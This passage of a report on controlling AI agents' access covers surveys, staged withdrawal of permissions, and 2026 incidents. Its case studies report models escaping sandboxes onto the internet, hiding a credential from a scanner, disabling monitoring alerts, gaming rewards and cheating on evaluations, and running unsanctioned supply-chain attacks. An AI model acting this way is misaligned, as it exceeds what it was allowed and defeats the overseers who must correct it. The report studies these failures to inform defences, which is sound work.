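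The Illumio figures show that reported visibility depends heavily on which question leaders are asked. A leader who can see which systems an agent connects to may honestly claim visibility but still be unable to find out what the agent did there. The EMA survey shows a similar gap between confidence and practice. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 47% of respondents couldn't reliably list all their agents and 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of one agent's past 30 days. An operator's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for any of the seven indicators.

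Some of the results are less precise than they look. Delinea's 87% includes suspected cases, and Clubic reports that about three-quarters of those leaders had confirmed a case. Few of 1Password's respondents could have measured how much data their agents touched, so the two-to-one ratio is probably based on estimates.

Press reports also misread one of the EMA results. The survey found that 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 29% of all organisations surveyed suffered measurable harm and another 36% had near misses. So nearly half of the organisations whose agents exceeded their scope suffered harm, but SecureWorld and IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* put that share at 29%.

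IT Brew quotes the EMA report as claiming that the gap between agents' permissions and their needs grows over time and directly produces the 65% incident rate. That's plausible, since only 34% of respondents checked authorisation when an agent tried to act. But the survey questioned people only once, so it can't show that the gap is growing or caused the incidents.

The surveys contain only indirect evidence about pace. In the Illumio survey, 70% of respondents said they let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Delinea (2026) asked about pace more directly in a separate October survey of 1,000 finance leaders in Britain and the United States. Among the 879 who used AI in critical business applications, only 11% said that governance and security controls were keeping pace with its deployment. Fewer than half of the finance leaders continuously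 monitored the combined risk of access across applications. These answers suggest that many organisations are widening access faster than they can check it, but none of the surveys compared the two rates.

#### How long detection takes

Estimates of how long it takes to detect an agent acting outside its scope vary widely. In Delinea's September survey, 55% of organisations took at least a day to notice. In the EMA survey, 32% said they could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work. Another 8% would find it only at a scheduled review, and 4% only after it had done measurable harm.

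Other surveys measured detection times for different events. Akeyless, which sells identity security, surveyed 400 leaders and reports an average of 14 hours to detect a compromised agent in *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026). Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports about seven hours for insider incidents of any kind, from a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix. The SANS Institute (2026) found that 68% of organisations detected attacks on user accounts and other identities within 24 hours.

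These figures can't all describe the same thing. If 55% of cases take at least 24 hours, the average must be at least 13 hours, not seven. This could be because the questions differed. Delinea asked about the most recent case, while EMA asked what respondents believed they could do. People also tend to notice a compromised account because something breaks, whereas an agent may read the wrong folder without breaking anything.

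All the figures leave out cases that nobody discovered, and so would the shop's own average. The shop can get a better estimate by planting test cases. Suppose the security lead makes the assistant's account open a dummy customer record outside its scope 20 times over three months, without warning the staff. The alert catches 12 of these within an hour, the daily log check finds another five, and nobody notices the other three. It is more useful to report that the shop detects 60% of cases within an hour and 85% within a day than to report the median time to notice, which is less than an hour but covers only the 17 detected cases. The shop can also use the three missed cases to fix its monitoring.

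## Pulling access back, with cases from 2026

Suppose the shop's alert goes off in week 11 because the assistant has emailed a customer's order history to a stranger. The assistant holds nine listed permissions, including one to manage accounts across the support system, and it is still answering other emails. The shop has to remove these permissions quickly and in the right order.

### The order of withdrawal

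1. Stop new grants. Nobody may add or renew a permission for the assistant, and leases stop renewing automatically.
2. Withdraw the permissions that send information out or change something, before those that only read.
3. End the assistant's live sessions as well as cancelling its credentials.
4. Preserve the logs, along with copies of the assistant's memory and instructions.
5. Find out what else the assistant could reach, even if nothing suggests that it did.
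6. Restore access by stage, with new evidence for each stage.

New grants have to stop before withdrawal begins, because withdrawal makes tasks fail. A colleague who hasn't heard about the leak may see that the assistant can't send email and try to help by giving it a new token.

In week 11 the shop should start the second step by removing the assistant's power to manage accounts, since the assistant could use it to create a new account or restore a permission that someone has just removed. The shop should remove email next, because both known routes by which a stranger can get customers' data depend on it, and then refunds, address changes and edits to records. Read access can wait a few minutes, because the assistant can't leak what it reads once the shop has closed every outward channel. If the shop isn't sure it has listed all those channels, it should cut the assistant's network connection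 entirely.

Many services check a credential only when a session begins, so an agent that has already logged in can keep working after the credential is cancelled, until the session closes. The shop also has to disable the assistant's account rather than delete it, because deletion can remove the records that tie actions to the account.

In the fifth step, the shop uses the inventory to change every password and key that the assistant could have read, and to check the ticket notes for instructions that the billing agent might still follow. It also looks for the same weakness elsewhere. After one of OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions in September 2026, the company searched for similar cases and found more, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Its monitoring had rated some of them as less serious than they were. In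 some cases, an agent's requests had reached outside services, but the review process had treated the agent's failure to find what it wanted as a sign that it hadn't got out.

Each restored permission should go into the grant log as a new grant and count towards the unchecked backlog, even if someone has tested it before, because the earlier test didn't prevent the incident.

### Why withdrawal takes time

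A service that receives a token usually checks with the issuer that the token is still valid, then stores the result so that it doesn't have to check every time. If it stores the result for an hour, a cancelled token can keep working for up to an hour, and for half an hour on average. An agent that reads two customer records a second could copy 3,600 records in that half hour. Storing the result for a minute would cut the average to 60 records, but the service would have to check up to 60 times as often.

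OpenAI accepted a delay of this kind in a system it announced on 9 November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job has an identification number, and that the software running the model checks whether the job is still authorised before producing any output. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from reusing stored answers to those checks. OpenAI put the check there because its researchers' own programs are scattered and change often, so it couldn't rely on each one to stop when instructed. If Control Room itself breaks down, the software refuses every request, which stops research but also prevents agents from running when there is no way to halt them.

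Stopping the model doesn't stop everything it has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a job's program may keep running after it loses authorisation, though it gets no more output from the model. In the shop, an email may be in the mail server's queue and a refund may be on its way to the bank. The procedure should therefore include holding the queue and asking the payment company to stop any refund it hasn't yet paid. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room and no figures on how often anyone has used it.

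The 35 seconds also begin only when somebody decides to stop the job. In the September incident, Mediafax reports, monitoring detected the problem after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which led to confusion about whether it should have. With Control Room, the run could have ended within about 19 minutes if someone had immediately decided to stop it, but with the same confusion it might have lasted nearly as long as it did. OpenAI already had its 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts, but such a rule helps only if the person on duty knows it covers the alert they are reviewing.

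#### Information that has already left

Withdrawing an AI system's access cannot recover information that someone else has already copied. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mild example from an internal test based on a public programming contest. The model was told to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but it also published them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by a model from Anthropic.

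An operator can sometimes undo what a model has learned. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a February training run in which a model began to game its rewards, for instance by adding excessive disclaimers to seem honest. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. The shop can do something similar by clearing its assistant's memory, but the stranger will still have the email. The shop can then only try to make the leaked information less useful, which is easy for a password and nearly impossible for an order history.

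### Access that operators gave and limits that failed

Several companies pulled access back in 2026, but not always because they had widened it too far. In some cases an operator had chosen to give an agent more freedom, while in others it had relied on a limit that didn't work.

| Case | Access the operator meant to give | State of the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Long unattended runs for some employees, inside a sandbox | The model got round the sandbox |
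| UK AI Security Institute test of Claude Mythos 5 | The live internet | No network limit to fail |
| OpenAI's July cyber evaluation | A research environment without internet | Agents broke through |
| OpenAI's September training run | No internet | A configuration error left a gap |
| Anthropic's outside evaluations | No internet | Never in force |
| Australian Medicare portal | Web searches for public information | The agent went beyond public files |

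Only the first two rows describe cases where someone deliberately gave an agent more access, so they are the best evidence on whether such a decision went too far. In cases where a limit was never in force, nobody considered the extra access or decided how much to give. Those cases can still inform staged plans, because each stage depends on the remaining limits working. If they aren't working, the operator has collected its evidence under a level of access it didn't know about.

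eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that in the British test, researchers at the institute deliberately switched on network access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The model then took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute said the model hadn't escaped its sandbox, and found no resulting real-world harm. Because the test covered one model with its usual safeguards off, it provides little evidence about customers' versions, which keep them on.

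### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI lifted the limit on how long a model could run unattended. It had trained the model to work alone for very long periods and let some employees use it under monitoring. Through that monitoring, OpenAI found behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and it suspended access to the model.

One of the failures was the publication on GitHub, which required the model to spend about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox. Earlier models had given up and returned to the user when they met the same obstacle. A test that ended after 45 minutes would have missed the escape. In a separate task, the model disguised a credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it, and told the user why. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

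OpenAI made four changes before restoring access. It built new tests from the failures, and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, because its models had done this less well in longer runs. It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It also gave users an easier way to inspect what the model had done. OpenAI then replayed some of the old situations with the new safeguards, as an earlier section described, and restored limited access.

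OpenAI rated the actions that the safeguards missed in this replay as low severity. In one, without good reason, the model explored its user's other running machines and tried but failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it was permitted to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. I'd rate the second by what it would have done had it worked, since an operator can't count on the next command timing out.

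When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the model may continue. This limits the disruption from false alarms, but the user is the person who most wants the work finished. OpenAI has also been tuning the safeguards to interrupt less often. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access returned, but without the number of runs, that result puts no useful bound on the failure rate.

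The case has a large flaw as evidence about gradual expansion, because the longer runs came with a new model. The failures may have been due to the length of the runs, the model's greater ability, or both. The case still shows that tests built for short runs can miss what happens in long ones, so an operator who lengthens runs needs tests of about the same length.

#### The argument for iterative deployment

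OpenAI sees the episode as support for iterative deployment, which means releasing a system to a few users, learning from what goes wrong, and then widening access. It reasons that no fixed set of tests can reveal every behaviour, because test conditions never quite match real use. Some failures will therefore appear only after deployment, and it's better to find them while few people use the system and someone is ready to switch it off. In this case the company found the problems early and switched the model off, which set back its own research to some extent.

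The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for withdrawing the model and describing the episode in detail, but doubted that the company can rely on this approach for long. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, he argues that a model which gets around restrictions to finish its task has an underlying fault, and that better monitoring only catches the symptoms until the model learns to avoid the monitor. He thinks iterative deployment works if developers use each failure to find the fault, but becomes a "time bomb" if they patch the latest symptom and carry on.

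OpenAI addressed a cause by training the model to remember instructions, and added a monitor that catches actions whatever their cause. The replay can't settle the dispute, because it used situations that OpenAI already knew about. Events later in the year somewhat favour Mowshowitz's view, because OpenAI's agents kept getting past limits in new ways, although these were other models in other settings.

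Iterative deployment also works only if early failures are small. Publishing a training method on GitHub was embarrassing, but an agent with access to payments or to other companies' systems could do serious harm on its first day, even with only three users.

### Restoring work after the Hugging Face incident

In July, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations broke out of a research environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI hadn't meant to give the agents internet access, but they gained it through weaknesses in infrastructure that research jobs shared. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity, but it acknowledged in a later technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals it had could have triggered an earlier response.

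OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company pulled back its models' access. It first stopped its most advanced models in research clusters from working on any run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a narrower way to execute code, then decided whether each remaining training run, evaluation or other job could safely resume. Separately, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

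Restoring access job by job is slow, but a single restart date is worse, because either every job waits for the one that needs the most repair or the riskiest job comes back with the rest.

A job could resume only with stronger isolation, so that breaking into one job or one supporting service wouldn't be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also removed some shared services and reduced permanent privileges. It required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. Until then, it had focused its monitoring on the jobs it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every run that used tools.

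OpenAI tightened the conditions on Astra, an upcoming model, after concluding on 7 August that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. It required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and applied its strictest security to Astra's workloads. On 18 August many of those workloads were still waiting to move to the new, more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which makes sense because that work produces evidence for restoring the rest.

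Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing needed to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting delays to research. A company under commercial pressure will be tempted to shorten the next restoration, so it helps to write down the conditions for restoring access for each job before anyone knows how long they'll take to meet.

### The September pause and the restart

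Those controls didn't prevent the next escape. On 20 September an agent in a training run, trying to identify the author of a blog post, reached a public chatbot through the gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, along with other work in which they used tools. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on American government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future.

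ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after stopping them. OpenAI told the public about the restart three weeks later, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October.

OpenAI's stated condition depended on its own confidence, so its actions during the pause are more informative. It added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent the September escape on its own, and cut off training from the internet. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. Teams of AI agents then attacked the research environments and found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before restarting.

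OpenAI said the attacks had revealed no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and the long-running model's behavior had shown that some agents will put in the effort.

Outside reviewers were more cautious. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published the results of a pilot review on 22 October. They had found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

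Within a week of the restart, agents also interfered with an internal monitoring system during two internal coding tasks (on 3 and 6 October, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI’ın yapay zekaları kendi güvenlik denetimini devre dışı bıraktı*). OpenAI hadn't placed either incident in its most serious category, so neither run stopped automatically. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI doesn't yet have "a satisfying explanation" for what the agents did. Because the tasks were internal, the incidents aren't evidence that the internet ban failed. But OpenAI's case for restarting relied partly on improved monitoring, and monitoring that agents can weaken is a poor basis for giving them more access.

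Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Withholding access is much easier than withdrawing it later. To judge whether the second release was justified, an outsider would want both models' results on the same tests of staying within scope.

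More outside evidence may come. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal models and systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. California sued OpenAI in the same week, so people the company didn't choose will now question its decisions to restore access. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

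### Anthropic's evaluations with an open connection

Anthropic's incidents happened while an outside partner it had hired was testing its models' cyber abilities, with the usual cyber safeguards deliberately off. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the partner's environment and left the connection open, so the limit existed only in the instructions. The models then gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

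Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. In July, after OpenAI disclosed an escape of its own, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents spread across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Before this, it had generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the runs had finished. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

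Nobody had decided to give these models internet access, so this isn't a case of a planned stage going too far, but it shows that a false belief about a limit can affect an agent's behaviour as well as the operator's. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real because they'd been told everything was simulated. It also found recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions on the real internet to solve a narrow task. It now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the new wording still makes sense if the network limit fails.

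The company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Before internal evaluations resumed, Anthropic had built a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person, and had moved high-risk tests into stronger sandboxes. Outside partners had to commit to a set of practices:

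- Confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access.
- Let the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without an internet connection.
- Check that the task can be solved, since agents facing an impossible task tend to look outside its scope.
- Monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model goes out of scope.

By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most training had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a better classifier.

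Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Like OpenAI, it has since built tests from the incidents, including one in which a misconfigured task can't be solved within its permitted scope.

#### The April freeze

An earlier pause at Anthropic bears more directly on the problem of pace. By spring, its staff were producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, creating the kind of growing unchecked backlog described in the previous section. Automated checks flagged suspect environments for people to judge, and faults accumulated faster than anyone could fix them.

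In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the review process, and every environment that needed fixing had to pass the new review before entering another training run. During the freeze they flagged more than 10% of the environments, for problems ranging from rewards a model could game to tasks that didn't work.

Training environments aren't permissions, so the comparison is limited, but the remedy is the same as for a backlog alarm. The reviewers remained a weak point, because some dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in use.

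Anthropic also decided in April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. Most teams had met them by early summer. Among other things, they reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to customer data and blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which is where the July incidents turned up. When an operator reviews its agents' access, it should include the environments where it tests them.

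### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, and opened both public and private files. Mediafax reports that, according to the Australian authorities, the agent did not access anyone's personal data, and that the portal doesn't handle medical records or individual payments.

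OpenAI identified the incident on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of its models' past activity. It told the affected organisation, the Australian government, 30 days later, on 10 September.

The agent needed the web for its task, and that access was enough for it to reach the portal. The case is therefore weak evidence about gradual expansion, but it shows how much a routine permission to use the web can include. An operator who lists this permission as "read public information" describes the agent's intended use and leaves out what else it can reach.

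The 54 days matter for the fourth step of the withdrawal procedure, because if the shop deletes its logs after 30 days, it could never find an incident like this one by looking back. The shop should keep its logs for much longer than the longest delay in its own detection tests, since those tests didn't find the worst cases.

The other 30 days passed after OpenAI knew. During that time, the portal's owner had no warning from OpenAI to prompt it to check its records or close the way in. The Straits Times reports that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A withdrawal procedure should name the person who tells outsiders and set a deadline that starts when the operator first has good reason to suspect a problem. If the shop waited a month to tell a customer that it had leaked their order history, a stranger who knew what they'd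 bought could spend that month sending them convincing messages about a missing parcel.

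## Which limits should stay as systems become more capable

The strongest argument for keeping limits as systems improve is that a more capable model can do more with the same permissions. The agent that got into the Medicare portal had ordinary permission to use the web, and a weaker model with that permission might have found only public files. An operator who installs a stronger model therefore widens the agent's effective access, even if its permissions stay the same.

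### Stronger models on the same network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested successive models on the same simulated company network, called The Last Ones. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

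Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer version also finished a second exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so it was probably better.

A small gain in skill at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of completing a long attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps succeeds independently. A model that completes the attack 30% of the time would have a success rate of 96.3% per step, and one that completes it 60% of the time would have a rate of 98.4%. Real steps aren't independent, and a model can retry. Still, an operator who tested only single actions might see a gain of two percentage points and conclude that the upgrade changed little.

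In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The network took five months to build, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), but the Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

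The security controls in Zero Energy are limits that held against Sol but not against Astra. Leaving a limit in place therefore doesn't ensure that it still works, so someone has to retest it with the model now running.

#### What the simulations cannot show

AISI gave the models network access and told them to attack, so the results show what a model could do if someone instructed or hijacked it, not how often it would attack on its own initiative. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody to respond to it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the models' safeguards were off and that a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended.

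Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI considers its results a lower bound, since a bigger budget or a human helper could improve them.

Sceptics also reply, as the research organisation Epoch AI describes, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release led to no catastrophe. That is a reasonable answer to alarm about the world at large. It is less reassuring to an operator whose agent already has credentials inside the company network, because attackers who hijack that agent start with the access that The Last Ones gave its models.

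### Why a model change reopens the approval

An approval is a judgement about a particular model holding particular permissions. Write H(m, P) for the worst harm that model m could cause with permissions P, and h for the most harm the operator will accept. Approving the first model, m₁, amounts to a claim that

H(m₁, P) ≤ h

If the new model, m₂, can do everything the old model, m₁, could and more, then H(m₂, P) is at least as large as H(m₁, P) and may exceed h. The operator can't tell from the old approval whether it does. Adding permissions to P creates the same problem, which is why an upgrade counts as an expansion. When the model changes, the operator should therefore reconsider the approval of every permission the agent already has.

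Moving to a weaker model should also reopen the decision about which limits to keep. A weaker model may be less dangerous if an attacker misuses it, but it may make ordinary mistakes more often, and the earlier tests measured a different model's mistakes.

The operator also has to notice when the model has changed. Both versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, and AISI pointed out that capability can jump without a new release. AISI also found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes the capability that tests measure. An operator who lets the same model work longer on each task should therefore treat this as a change of model, even if its permissions and version number stay the same.

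Reopening an approval takes time. At 1 point a week, the shop's reviewers would need 25 weeks to recheck the assistant's 25 points. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, task length would more than double again before the reviewers finished.

This puts a rough upper bound on how much access an operator can keep properly checked:

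largest checked access = points checked per week × weeks between model changes

If the shop upgrades every 12 weeks, it can keep at most 12 points checked, and fewer if its reviewers also spend time on new grants. It can raise that limit by automating tests or upgrading less often. Otherwise it has to give up some of the 25 points. It can also keep the most dangerous permissions with the old model while the new one goes through observe-only trials.

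The recheck may well lead to wider access. OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than Sol, and a better-aligned model may make fewer of the mistakes that led the operator to set a limit. OpenAI still tightened its own limits when it moved to Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists encryption of the model's saved copies and extra checks for unauthorised behaviour among the new measures.

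### Permanent damage, misleading skill and dependence

A better model may make irreversible mistakes, such as deleting the wrong archive, less often, but those mistakes still can't be undone. Operators also tend to give better models more work. If an upgrade halves the error rate and the operator then assigns four times as many tasks, the number of errors doubles.

Skill is also poor evidence of trustworthiness. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol set a record on a test of command-line programming. When METR tried to measure how long a task the model could complete, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. Buntz (2026) explains in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the cheating made the measurement useless. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. An operator looking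 only at completed tasks would have seen the higher estimate.

OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned in general, but AISI reported in September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. Both findings can be true, because a model can behave better on average and worse in one kind of situation. An operator whose agent publishes software should give more weight to AISI's finding than to OpenAI's general claim.

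OpenAI also found that Astra is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. If the operator relies on reading that reasoning to monitor the agent, the upgrade may have weakened the monitoring while making the agent more capable.

Limits should also stay because organisations come to depend on the access they grant. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at Illumio, told Help Net Security that companies put off restricting a new agent until they understand it better, because nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells products that restrict access, so it benefits from this view, but it is easy to see how this would happen in the shop.

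Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 emails a week that used to take staff three minutes each, or 50 hours in total. After a year, the people who did that work have other jobs. Suspending the assistant for a week would now leave 1,000 customers waiting, so the manager has a strong reason to decide that an alert was probably false. If the shop had refused the access at the start, staff would still be spending 50 hours a week on email, but the shop would have kept people who could do the work. A shop that grants the access can reduce its dependence by having staff answer the mail one day a month.

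### The case against lasting limits

An agent that has to wait for permission leaves useful work undone every week, while the accidents that the limit prevents are never seen. The loss grows as models improve, because a stronger model could have done more. Stronger models also make fewer ordinary mistakes, so a limit that made sense for last year's model may be mostly waste this year.

Limits can also make an organisation less secure. After the Zero Energy result, Haigh advised organisations to find and fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. A defensive agent that needs approval for every repair may miss that deadline, while an attacker's agent can act without approval. Staff who find the approved agent too restricted may connect their own, which nobody monitors. People who must approve an agent's actions may stop reading the requests, and the approvals then cause delay without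 adding protection. Narrow access also hides faults that appear only in real use, so the operator finds them later, when more people rely on the system. This is the main argument for iterative deployment.

#### Weighing lost work against rare damage

Whether a limit is worth its cost depends on how much damage it prevents. The shop handles 1,000 tasks a week. Suppose it pays £300 a week for a person to review the assistant's work, and the review catches every failure of the kind in question. All figures except the number of tasks are invented.

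| | Wrong delivery date | Leak of many customers' records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage from one failure | £5 | £50,000 |
| Failures the review must prevent to pay for itself | 60 a week | One every 167 weeks |
| Failure rate at which it breaks even | 6% | 1 in 167,000 tasks |
| Clean tasks needed to show that the rate is lower | 50 | 500,000 |
| Time to collect them | Less than a day | Nearly ten years |

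The number of clean tasks comes from the 3/n rule. For wrong dates, the critics of limits are right, because the shop can find out within a day whether the review is worth paying for. For large leaks, no realistic trial could show that the review is unnecessary, and the shop would have changed models many times before a long enough trial ended. The 3/n rule also doesn't cover attackers, which makes the calculation for leaks even less favourable. The shop's best option is to reduce the possible damage, for example by restricting the lookup to one customer, and then repeat the calculation with the smaller figure.

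#### Unapproved agents, unread approvals and hidden faults

Operators can only partly prevent the use of unapproved agents. They can keep outright bans few, answer other requests quickly, and enforce limits at the service that holds the data, so that they apply to any agent that connects. These measures don't stop an employee from copying customer records into a chatbot on their own phone. A limit that causes enough of these bypasses may do more harm than good, so operators should count the bypasses they discover among the limit's harms.

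The problem of people approving requests without reading them is easier to solve. A limit that has to last shouldn't depend on anyone's attention, so software should block the action without requesting approval. Automated approval avoids fatigue but can still be persuaded to accept vague consent, so it's also unsuitable for actions that should never happen.

The objection about hidden faults is the hardest to answer. It holds for actions that are small and easy to reverse, and there the operator should try the access early on a few real cases. Where one mistake would do permanent damage, real use is an unacceptable way to look for faults, because the operator would find a fault only when it did the damage. Trials on a copy of the system will find some of these faults but not all. The rest do no harm while the limit holds but become dangerous if somebody lifts it in a hurry, so the operator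 should lift such a limit slowly.

### Sorting the limits

Operators can sort their limits into three groups. Some are ceilings, which the normal approval process can't lift. Operators may remove others permanently once they have enough evidence, and may lift the rest only briefly, through a lease. Four criteria help operators decide which group a limit belongs in.

**Reversibility** depends on how quickly someone notices a mistake as well as on whether a remedy exists. If the payment company can cancel a refund within 24 hours, and the shop notices wrong refunds as quickly as it noticed the planted cases in its tests, the shop could reverse about 85% of them. If the mail server holds each message for only ten minutes, most bad emails will be sent before anyone notices them.

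**Reach** is the number of people or systems that an action can affect. A reply to one customer has little reach, while a change to the template for all replies has a lot. Reach can be indirect. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have authority to approve someone else's access to it. When sorting limits, the operator should treat the power to approve access as access itself.

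**Detectability** is the chance that someone will notice misuse. Customers will complain if a parcel goes to the wrong address, but they won't know if an agent has copied their records. Permission to edit the logs is especially dangerous because it makes every other kind of misuse harder to detect.

**Cost of delay** is what the organisation loses while the agent waits for a person. A customer can usually wait until morning for a refund, but an attacker may exploit a known security hole in the web server before then.

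| Permission | Can someone undo it in time? | Reach | Will someone notice misuse? | Cost of delay | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit or delete the logs | No | Every later investigation | Probably not | Low | Ceiling |
| Grant permissions to itself or other agents | Not reliably | Whatever those permissions open | Only if someone compares actual access with the grant log | Low | Ceiling |
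| Reply to verified customers about deliveries | No | One customer at a time | Usually | Moderate, every day | Lift on evidence |
| Refund up to £20 | Usually | One small payment | Usually, in the accounts | Moderate, every day | Lift on evidence |
| Install an urgent security fix | Usually, from a backup | The whole web shop | Yes, if the site breaks | High for a few hours | Lift briefly |

No single criterion decides which limits should stay. An email can't be recalled, but a wrong reply to a verified customer about their own parcel affects only one person, so the shop can lift that limit if the evidence supports it. An assistant that can email any address it chooses could leak the whole customer database. The shop should therefore split "send mail" into two permissions, one for replying to verified customers about their own parcels and one for emailing any address, and keep the limit on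 the second even as the assistant becomes more capable. When a permission seems too useful to forbid but too dangerous to grant, the shop should first try splitting it this way.

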